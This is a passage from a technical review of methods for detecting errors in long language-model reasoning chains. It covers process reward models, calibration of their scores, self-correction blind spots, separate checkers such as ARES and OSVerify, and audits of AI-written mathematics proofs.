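|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Final answers only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
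| None | Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Human marks (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

On Omni-MATH, the model trained on labels from repeated completions accepted 95% of the error-free solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones. This is expected when the labels often mark steps with recoverable errors as correct.

The ranking does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the training chains differ too. Jia and colleagues used their method to train a newer base model, Qwen3-4B, on PRM800K chains labeled only for whether they contained an error. It scored 64.3, close to the same model trained on every step label. When they replaced up to 20% of the sound training chains with flawed ones still labeled "sound", the score fell only to 62.0. This suggests that the method tolerates training chains that reach the right answer through flawed working,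 but 20% is the bottom of the range that Ding and colleagues found for such chains.

Sun and colleagues tested both process reward models and general-purpose models that they asked to find the first error:

| Scorer | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben (science and logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, thinking | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 80.1 | 58.9 |
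| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |

The two process reward models are nearly as good as the general-purpose models on mathematics, which they were trained on, but much worse elsewhere. In flawed LSR-Ben solutions, the four best process reward models missed the first error 53% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the four best general-purpose models. However, the general-purpose models more often wrongly flagged a step before the first error, and GPT-5.5 without thinking did so in 42% of flawed solutions. Using both types might catch more errors, because process reward models were weakest on errors of knowledge and general-purpose models were weakest on errors of calculation.

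F1 is a harsh measure if the only question is whether a chain contains an error, because naming the wrong step counts as a failure. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report that a scorer limited to earlier steps found the first error in 49.2% of cases, named another step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. It therefore flagged an error in about 87% of cases. When they also provided the later steps, the share with the wrong step fell to 15.7%, largely because the scorer no longer marked useful detours as errors. Anyone assessing a finished chain has the later steps and might as well use them. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, against 74.3 for GenPRM-7B, an earlier model half its size. Zhang and colleagues also list 87.9 for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, so specialised training has not yet beaten good general reasoning on this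 test.

Solutions in ProcessBench average about seven steps, so a high score on the benchmark would not establish that a scorer works on long chains. If false alarms are equally likely at every step, a scorer that wrongly flags 1% of error-free seven-step solutions would wrongly flag 51% of error-free 500-step chains.

A process reward model's success at picking answers is an even weaker indicator of how well it detects errors. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten process reward models each choose the best of eight attempts at each mathematics problem. The models' average accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 60.8%, although their ProcessBench scores range from below 30 to above 70.

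### Product or minimum

Two common ways to turn step scores into a chain score are to multiply them and to take the lowest. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were, the product is exactly the probability of an error-free chain, by the same chain rule as in the compounding formula. Consider two chains of ten steps:

| Correctness scores | Product | Minimum |
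|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.98, one at 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ten at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The minimum overstates the chance that the chain is correct in both cases, and by a wide margin in the second, where ten small risks combine into a 40% chance of an error.

Multiplying the scores gives the wrong answer when each score covers the whole text so far. Suppose the third step of a ten-step chain is doubtful and lowers the score from 1 to 0.60, while the other nine steps are certainly fine. The score stays at 0.60 to the end, so the chain has a 60% chance of being error-free. Multiplying all ten scores counts the same doubt eight times and gives 0.60^8, or 1.7%.

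One of Jia and colleagues' examples has this pattern. The problem asks for distinct integers, but the third of four steps uses the number 2 twice. The estimated error probabilities for the four steps are 18%, 3%, 84% and 94%. The last step adds its numbers correctly but gets a high error probability because the earlier error remains in the text. The last step's score alone implies a 6% chance that the chain is sound, while multiplying all four steps' probabilities of being correct gives 0.8%.

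For success scores, the last score already estimates the chance that the answer is right, so neither method is correct in general. Ten scores of 0.90 mean a 90% chance, not the 35% that comes from multiplying them.

Researchers mostly use a chain's overall score to rank attempts, which only requires the scores to be in the right order. Following earlier papers, Jia and colleagues multiply the step scores from some reward models and take the minimum for others. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the last step's score picks answers slightly better than the product of all the step scores. Neither this finding nor Jia and colleagues' choice of methods shows which one gives an accurate probability.

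On long chains, multiplying step scores gives a good estimate only if the scores are extremely accurate. In the running example, every step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, and the chain has a 39% risk of containing an error. If a scorer gave every step 0.9999, the estimated risk would be 5%, and if it gave every step 0.99, the estimate would be 99%.

If each step in a 500-step chain has a 0.999 probability of being correct and errors are independent, the chain has a 39% chance of containing an error. A scorer that gives every step 0.99 is off by only 0.009 per step, which would look excellent in a calibration test, but it puts the chance of an error in the chain at 99%. To keep the chain estimate within 5 percentage points of 39%, the average step score has to be within about 0.017 percentage points of the true value. A benchmark of a few thousand solutions can't confirm that precision.

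The minimum avoids this compounding, but even with perfect scores it would imply a risk of 0.1% instead of 39%. With noisy scores, it picks out the scorer's worst mistake. If 1% of sound steps score below 0.5, almost every 500-step chain will contain at least one such step. For long chains, it is safer to treat the product or the minimum as a ranking score and calibrate it on labelled chains of similar length.

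### Overestimated success

Even when read as the probability of success from a given step, the scores are often much too high. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, cut chains at different points, had the same model complete them many times, and compared the share of completions that reached the right answer with the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They then corrected the scores and measured the calibration error again.

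| Model that wrote the chains | Questions | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Part of this overestimation probably comes from reading a score for a step's correctness as the probability that the model will eventually succeed. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's training labels were filtered for agreement between different sources, to make it better at identifying wrong steps. A correct opening step on an AIME problem may therefore deserve a high score even if the model will almost certainly fail later. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues also found overestimation in a process reward model trained on repeated completions.

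Their correction replaces the single score with estimates of several quantiles, such as a low value that the true success rate should exceed 90% of the time. For a quantile β, a predicted rate r and an observed rate p, the training penalty is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the model learns to give cautious estimates. Simpler corrections that rescale every score in the same way often failed on AIME. They cannot lower the scores on hard questions without also changing those on easy ones.

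The calibration errors on AIME are low partly because the models rarely solve its problems. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of them, so a constant estimate near zero would look almost perfectly calibrated. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected error on AIME is 0.08, but it rises to 0.40 if all bins count equally regardless of how many estimates they contain. The few high estimates, which are the ones a user would rely on, can still be badly wrong.

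Park and colleagues also showed that overestimating the probability of success leads to too few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a user who wants a 99% chance of at least one right answer needs about ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) attempts, which is 2 if p is 0.9 and 21 if p is 0.2. They used this rule to decide how many attempts to run on each MATH problem, up to 64. With uncorrected scores, they ran about one attempt per problem, and Llama-3.2-1B answered 23% correctly. With corrected scores, they ran 64% of the maximum number of attempts and accuracy rose to 46%, close to the 48% from always running 64.

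*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) offers another correction, which uses optimal transport, a method for mapping one distribution onto another. The correction keeps the estimated quantiles in order, so that the 10% quantile never exceeds the 50% quantile, and it can give a bound at any level. It calibrated scores much better than quantile regression when the process reward model already ranked chains reliably.

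### Scores with a measure of reliability

A success score of 0.75 may rest on good evidence or be little more than a guess. Li and colleagues train a model to output both a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which together define a distribution over the true chance of success. Its standard deviation is

√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.19 if κ is 4 and 0.07 if κ is 40. The model is trained to assign high probability to the observed count, such as 12 right answers in 16 completions, rather than to reproduce the ratio 12/16 exactly. An estimate that doesn't fit the count is penalized more if it is confident.

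When choosing among 16 attempts at mathematics problems with images, Li and colleagues penalised attempts with many uncertain steps. Accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with an ordinary process reward model, depending on the base model. In a separate test, they used up to a third fewer tokens by stopping sampling once one attempt was reliably ahead. Both results show that κ is useful for choosing attempts, which is easier than estimating the probability of error accurately.

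A high κ can also mislead someone who uses the scorer on another model's chains. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the error of a success score into two parts:

score − success rate of the user's model = (score − success rate of the labelling model) + (success rate of the labelling model − success rate of the user's model)

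Suppose a step scores 0.85, and from that step the model that completed the training chains would succeed 80% of the time and the user's model 50%. The score is 0.35 too high for the user's model, and 0.30 of that error comes from the difference between the two models. More training data from the stronger model would not reduce that part. In experiments, errors centred on zero when the same model produced the labels and the test completions, but scores were too high on average when a weaker model produced the test completions.

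Qiao and colleagues combine several scorers, giving more weight to those that best explain held-out completion counts. They then multiply each weight by exp(−r/β), where r is that scorer's estimate and β controls how strongly the method favours lower estimates. If two equally reliable scorers give 0.9 and 0.5 and β is 0.5, the combined score is 0.62 instead of 0.70. They report more accurate scores overall, but this adjustment does not measure how much weaker the user's model is than the labelling model. If all the scorers give 0.9, the combined score is still 0.9, and if the user's model is the stronger one, the adjustment moves the score in the wrong direction. Sampling completions from the user's own model, as in Park and colleagues' correction, addresses the mismatch directly.

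### Chains that backtrack

Most labelling methods treat an error as permanent. The PRM800K annotators stopped at the first error, and researchers who train on their labels often mark every later step as wrong. This is appropriate for estimating the probability that a chain contains an error. But reasoning models often correct themselves, and a scorer trained this way will keep reporting an error after the model has fixed it.

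Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead estimate two probabilities for each step: a *break* probability a, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a *repair* probability b, that it resolves an existing error. If g is the probability that the reasoning is free of unresolved errors, each step updates it as follows:

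new g = g × (1 − a) + (1 − g) × b

Suppose the model multiplies 17 by 4, gets 64 and then corrects itself. The probabilities might be:

| Step | Break | Repair | No unresolved error | No error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 17 × 4 = 64 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Check: it is 68 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The last column is the product of the (1 − a) terms. One model can therefore estimate both the chance of a chain error (90% here) and the chance that an error remains unresolved (5%). In the running example, a break probability of 0.1% and a repair probability of 1% at every step would give a 39% chance of a chain error but only a 9% chance of an unresolved error at the end. Errors near the end are the most likely to survive because few steps remain to repair them.

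The repair probabilities are less certain. Gan and colleagues train on a fifth of PRM800K and on chains labeled only for their final answer. PRM800K's human labels stop at the first error, so the reward model has to learn about repairs almost entirely from final answers. It cannot tell from a right answer which step fixed the error, or whether later steps never used the faulty one. Their method improved beam search, in which a scorer repeatedly keeps the most promising partial chains, by 5.6% on average over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. This result supports the general approach but does not test the repair estimates separately.

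Jia and colleagues propose representing the reasoning as a graph whose nodes are premises and conclusions, with arrows showing which conclusions follow from which. When the model retracts a conclusion, its node disappears. After every step, an ordinary process reward model scores a plain written version of the remaining graph. A fall in the estimated error probability indicates a repair, and a rise indicates a new error. In the pen example, "17 × 4 = 64" would disappear once the model replaced it with 68, and the error probability should fall.

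This proposal has not yet been tested on chains that backtrack. Using it would require building the graph from the text, and models often abandon an idea without saying so. A wrong node from an abandoned idea would still count as an error, even if the final answer did not depend on it. Most wrong steps in the chains that Lee and colleagues studied never fed into a final answer, so an estimate of uncorrected errors should include only nodes that the final answer depends on.

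## Searching a chain for errors

A general-purpose model can search a chain for mistakes and describe each one, which gives a reviewer specific claims to check. A process reward model, by contrast, often gives each step a score with no explanation. The search can be done by the model that wrote the chain or by a separate checker. Both miss many errors, so a search that finds nothing is only moderate evidence that the chain is sound.

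### Models checking their own work

Early attempts at self-checking went badly, as Tsui recounts in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues, also in 2023, traced much of the problem to locating errors, since models could often fix a mistake once someone pointed to it but could not find it themselves. Those models had little training in correcting their own work, whereas reasoning models now backtrack routinely.

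Tsui tested whether a model that leaves an error uncorrected lacks the knowledge to fix it or has the knowledge and doesn't use it. The test puts the same error either in the model's own response, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model then answers. For example, when the question is what 1 + 1 is, a model may stop without correcting "The answer is 3" if its response already contains those words, but it replies that the answer is 2 if they are in the user's message.

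The *blind spot* compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of recovering from errors falls when the same errors appear in its own response instead of the user's message. A fall from 80% to 20%, for example, is a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without reasoning first. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to real mistakes in mathematics solutions written by models. Two older closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had blind spots of 41.4% and 52.5%. Few closed models could be tested, because most don't let users write the beginning of the model's response.

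Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It brought several models close to the accuracy of their reasoning versions:

| Model | Right answers after its own error | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 86% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |

Reasoning models had a blind spot near zero. It was sometimes negative, meaning that they recovered slightly better from errors in their own text than from errors in other text.

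### Why the blind spot exists

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. The typical answer in the usual collections of example answers contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical answer in collections written by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. The blind spot shrank on mathematics problems too, although more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts. After this training, it still recovered from only 36% of the errors in its own text on school mathematics problems.

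The model's activations also differ depending on whether an error is in its own text or in the user's message. Tsui measured the average difference and shifted the activations towards the "user's message" side while the model was processing its own error, and the model then corrected more errors. Adding "Wait" barely moves the activations in this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

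One possible explanation is that a response already containing "The answer is 3" looks complete, so the model will most likely end it there, whereas a user's message always requires a reply. Adding "Wait" makes stopping unlikely. On the easiest questions, this tendency to stop could produce much of the blind spot even if the model had no special difficulty with its own errors.

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation of the blind spot, but it is inconsistent. They follow a small disturbance in the activations from token to token and argue that the blind spot exists exactly when a growth factor ρ is at least 1. In their theory, a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction if its effect on the activations exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But that threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least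 1, so any word with any effect at all would trigger a correction, and the blind spot would not persist.

### Planted and natural errors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from errors that a researcher planted. Tsui cautions that 64.5% therefore does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. When their own natural errors appeared in a user's message, models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. Showing a model its own chain as if someone else had written it takes little compute and is worth trying, but the model would correct few natural errors.

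Other experiments also found a large gap. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the working of reasoning models. In one case, the working ended with the resulting wrong answer, $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake. Three models in the DeepSeek-R1 family did this in 55–78% of school mathematics problems. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models on examples in which a planted error is followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They compared how often the models detected planted errors and natural ones.

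| Test | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 models: right answer after wrong working | 55–78% | 7–11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: notices a wrong Sudoku move | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-1B: notices a multiplication error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: notices a multiplication error | 100% | 78% |

For the DeepSeek-R1 models, the figure for natural errors is the share of chains with a wrong conclusion that still led to a right answer. Part of the gap between this figure and the one for planted errors is a selection effect, because a natural error still present at the end of the working is one the model has already failed to catch, while the planted errors include many it would have caught easily.

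Selection cannot explain the results of Wu and colleagues, because they cut each chain immediately after its first error and had the model continue from there. The errors they planted were also of the right kinds. For multiplication, their error generator reproduced 95–99% of the natural errors digit for digit within 10,000 attempts. The planted and natural errors differed in where they occurred. A model writes a wrong result where it assigns that result a high probability, so it is probably also inclined to accept the result when it reads it back. Even when the models noticed a natural error, they often repeated it in the "correction". These are very small models on toy problems, and the natural errors came from a twin of each model, trained only on correct chains, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

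A checker will probably miss a larger share of the errors in real chains than of errors planted to test it, especially if the checker is the model that wrote the chains.

### Separate checkers on long chains

A separate model at least has different weak points from the model that wrote the chain. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such checkers on long chains. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 chains by three early reasoning models on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average 4,418 tokens, and the researchers divided each into about 16 sections, one per subtask. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked the sections that contained errors.

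The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 40.8% averaged over chains. The early reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview scored 28.4% and 27.0%, and the best process reward model scored 29.2%.

These scores measure whether a checker finds every wrong section, which is harder than deciding whether the chain contains an error at all. They are also from early 2025, and current models would probably do much better. Some of the patterns may have lasted longer than the scores:

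- General-purpose checkers did worse as chains grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. Process reward models, which judge sections one after another, were steadier.
- Most checkers were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding errors of strategy. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36% on the first and 23% on the second.
- DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models.

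DeepSeek-R1's own chains may have been harder to check, which could explain the last result without a blind spot for its own errors. Calculation errors, the easiest kind to find, made up only 3.1% of the errors in its chains, compared with 17.9% in QwQ-32B-Preview's.

Even a weak checker can save a reviewer time. The five sections that the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest included, on average, 83% of the maximum possible number of wrong sections. Five sections chosen at random from a chain of 16 with a few wrong ones would include about 31%.

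In these chains, visible self-checking was also a poor sign of quality. About 68% of the passages in which the models reconsidered their work did not lead to a correct answer.

### Judging steps only from verified premises

An earlier error can mislead a checker that reads a chain from top to bottom. If step 4 contains a miscalculation and step 5 follows correctly from it, the checker may pass step 5 because it agrees with the text above it, even though step 5's conclusion is false. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called ARES. It relies on an *entailment model*, a language model that estimates the probability that a set of premises supports a claim.

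1. Start with the facts in the question as the only premises.
2. Estimate the probability that they support the first step.
3. Add that step to the premises with this probability, and otherwise discard it.
4. Do the same for each later step, using only the premises kept so far.
5. Repeat the whole process many times. The score of a step is its average probability over all the runs.

Suppose two three-step chains each have a first step that is sound with probability 0.6. In one chain, each later step follows only from the step before it. In the other, the model abandons its first idea and derives the conclusion directly from the question.

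| Step | Judged from all earlier text | ARES, each step depends on the last | ARES, first two steps abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 (conclusion) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

In the first version, 40% of the runs discard step 1, which leaves steps 2 and 3 unsupported, so doubt about step 1 also makes the conclusion doubtful. In the second version, discarding the first two steps doesn't weaken the conclusion.

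The last step's ARES score therefore estimates the probability that the conclusion rests on sound reasoning, so it addresses uncorrected errors. For chain errors, the ordinary scores are enough. Multiplying the first column gives 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6, the share of ARES runs that keep every step. Multiplying the ARES scores instead would give 0.22, because it would count the same doubt three times. You et al. used their scores to flag wrong steps and did not test them as probabilities for the whole chain, so anyone who uses them this way has to calibrate them first.

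ARES kept an F1 score of at least 89% on artificial chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to 30–40%. In these chains, the model had to derive symbols from one another using a list of rules. In one chain, it applied a rule that was not on the list to obtain the symbol SG, and then correctly applied a real rule to SG. A checker that used all the earlier text scored this last step 1, while ARES scored it 0.

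ARES's advantage nearly disappeared on natural chains. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES scored 0.708 on DeltaBench, and judging each step from all the earlier text scored 0.699, a difference well within the noise. (These scores also give credit for recognising correct sections, so they are not comparable with the 40.8% above.) With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ARES did worse than a checker that ignored the earlier steps. You et al. explain that errors spread less in natural chains and that annotators do not always mark the steps that inherit them. A checker gets no credit for catching an inherited error that the annotators left unmarked.

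They also had each method choose between a correct solution and an altered version of it. Using only the last step's score, ARES chose correctly 66% of the time, far more often than any other method. But judging each step from all the earlier text and averaging the scores did better, at 79%.

The "guarantees" in the paper's title are narrower than they sound. To keep every score within ε of its true average with probability 1 − δ, a chain of m steps needs

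N = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. Ten steps need 265 runs for a margin of 0.1 and 90% certainty, and 500 steps need about 460. The number of runs grows slowly, but each run judges every step, so a 500-step chain could take up to 230,000 judgments. In practice the method reuses repeated judgments and needs far fewer. The formula limits only the random error from using a finite number of runs. If the entailment model wrongly accepts a step every time, more runs will confirm the mistake.

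### Proposing errors and validating them

ARES requires a verdict on every step. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead separate the search for possible errors from the decision about whether they are real. They reason that finding an error requires searching the whole solution, while confirming one requires checking only a single claim. Their method, OSVerify, applies the earlier finding of Tyen and colleagues.

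1. **Split.** A model divides the solution into two parts at a suitable point, then divides each part again. With two rounds of splitting, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole, two halves and four quarters.
2. **Propose.** For each piece, a model reads the problem and the full solution, concentrates on that piece, and lists possible errors with reasons. The aim is to miss as little as possible, so false alarms are acceptable here.
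3. **Validate.** For each proposed error, a model reads the problem, the solution and that one proposal. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, meaning that it invalidates the solution. It does this 16 times.
4. **Decide.** The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any proposed error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

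If three proposed errors receive 2, 5 and 15 of 16 votes, the score is 15/16, or 0.94. The method takes the maximum because one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof. Minor slips don't count, so a rejection is evidence of an uncorrected error, not of just any error in the chain.

Nie and colleagues tested their idea about confirming errors on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to research-level mathematics problems with human validity labels. GPT-OSS-120B's votes on whole solutions separated flawed from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.68. Its votes on specific proposed errors separated the substantial ones from the rest with an AUROC of 0.90.

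The two figures measure different tasks, however. People labeled the whole solutions, while a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the proposed errors. The second figure therefore measures agreement with that model, and the two models could make the same mistakes. It also excludes errors that were never proposed.

The results for the complete method are better evidence. Nie and colleagues allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, because valid solutions to hard problems are rare and discarding one is a serious loss. They then measured how many flawed solutions each method rejected. All the methods used GPT-OSS-120B, a weak model chosen to imitate problems beyond a model's reach.

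| Flawed solutions rejected | Putnam100 (university competition) | Hard2Verify (recent competition problems) | FirstProof-Eval (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole solution | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 such judgments | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

The zeros mean that a single judgment rejected too many valid solutions to meet the limit, so the only permissible rule was to accept every solution. Adding votes helped little, and going from 16 to 64 did not change the result on FirstProof-Eval, because extra votes only measure more precisely how often the model would reject a given solution.

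OSVerify's 58% on the research problems is a clear improvement, but its miss rate is still 42%. The false rejection rate is also uncertain because the set contains only 35 valid solutions. A 5% limit allows one false rejection, and one in 35 is compatible with a true rate above 10%.

Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds for these figures using the same solutions they tested on, which inflates the results of every method that has a threshold. In a fairer test on the Putnam problems, they set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions (78%) and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones. The vote could meet the same target only by accepting every solution.

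As with process reward models, false alarms add up over a long chain, so a threshold chosen for short solutions may not suit long ones. OSVerify proposed an average of about 3.4 errors per solution on Hard2Verify. If the validator had a 1% chance of wrongly confirming each baseless proposal, independently of the others, an error-free 500-step chain with 50 such proposals would have a 39% chance of being rejected.

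The method also uses many tokens, about 187,000 per solution on Hard2Verify, roughly half for validation. But at every budget that Nie and colleagues compared on FirstProof-Eval, OSVerify rejected more flawed solutions than voting did when both were limited to 5% false rejections. The validator can also work with other ways of finding errors. When Nie and colleagues added it to a method that checks a proof in separate blocks, that method rejected 94% of flawed Hard2Verify solutions, up from 90%, under the same 5% limit.

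### Errors in research papers

Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints that OpenAI had produced with an internal model. In each one, it found a mistake that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. All the main conclusions held after the proofs were revised.

All 11 texts contained a chain error, yet none of the main results turned out to be false, which illustrates why the kind of error matters. The 11 papers addressed prominent problems and are not a random sample, so they don't show that all such preprints contain mistakes.

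Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes two more cases. Liu helped develop OSVerify and is an author of the proof in the first case, so these successes come from people with a stake in the method.

The first is a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places and suggested repairs. OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, so the search method probably mattered more than the model's strength.

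If a model reviews its reasoning chain twelve times and finds no error, the reviews probably share a weakness, as repeated attempts at a question often do, so the twelfth adds very little evidence to the first.

In the second case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis, and OSVerify found a major error that an earlier AI review had missed. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the error, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof.

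### One hundred planted errors

Using different checkers is one way to reduce shared weaknesses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. Papers differ from reasoning chains, but both are long arguments in which one flaw can undermine the conclusion.

| System | Planted errors found | Comments made |
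|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 |
| All systems together | 93 | |

Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while combining different general-purpose models found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the commercial tools brought the total to 93. Checking with a different model therefore seems to help much more than running the same one again. But the 11 systems that Litvak ranks all missed the same 7 errors. If they had missed errors independently, at their individual rates, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500.

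The high scores are hard to interpret because the test did not measure false alarms. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each paper, or seven for every planted error it found. The other comments probably included both genuine flaws in the original papers and baseless objections. A checker that comments on everything will find many errors, but its comments are almost no evidence of whether a given paper is sound. Pooling several checkers also combines their false alarms, so someone would need to validate each proposed error, as OSVerify does, before treating it as evidence.

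All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration.

Omissions can be just as serious in a proof. Nie and colleagues re-examined the Hard2Verify solutions and found that 5 of the 42 that experts had marked as valid were invalid. Four contained a false step. The fifth proved a lower bound but left out the matching upper bound, which takes a full page in the official solution.

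## What audits and formal proof checks have found

A user can calibrate the signals described so far only against chains that someone has already checked. These chains also give the base rate, the share of comparable chains that turn out to be wrong. Mathematics written by AI is the best-audited body of long machine reasoning, and published failure rates for these proofs range from under 1% to more than two-thirds. Much of that variation comes from which proofs people checked and how closely they read them. The audits cover finished proofs, not the private reasoning behind them, so they are mostly evidence about errors the model did not correct.

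### Three withdrawals in 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions.

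Three in 722 is 0.4%, which would make these proofs look extremely reliable. But it counts only the errors that came to light within a day, and nobody can read 722 research papers in a day. Roughly,

share found = share flawed × share of papers read closely × share of flaws that readers catch

The 0.4% withdrawal rate (3 of 722 papers) is only a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed, because it is not known how many of them anyone read closely. If people closely read a tenth of the papers and caught 80% of the flawed ones among them, a flaw rate of 5% would lead to about three withdrawals (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 722 = 2.9). If they read half of the papers and caught the same share, a flaw rate of about 1% would lead to three withdrawals.

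The figure also leaves out errors that OpenAI could fix, because the company says it withdraws only papers it cannot repair. Counting all 14 revisions as errors would raise the figure to 2.4%, though some revisions only clarified the text. Nie and colleagues' OSVerify found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, but none overturned a main result. This also suggests that chain errors are far more common than withdrawals.

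The denominator is also too large. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. None of the withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Three withdrawals among the roughly 400 papers without such code is a rate of 0.75%. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026), OpenAI had itself warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

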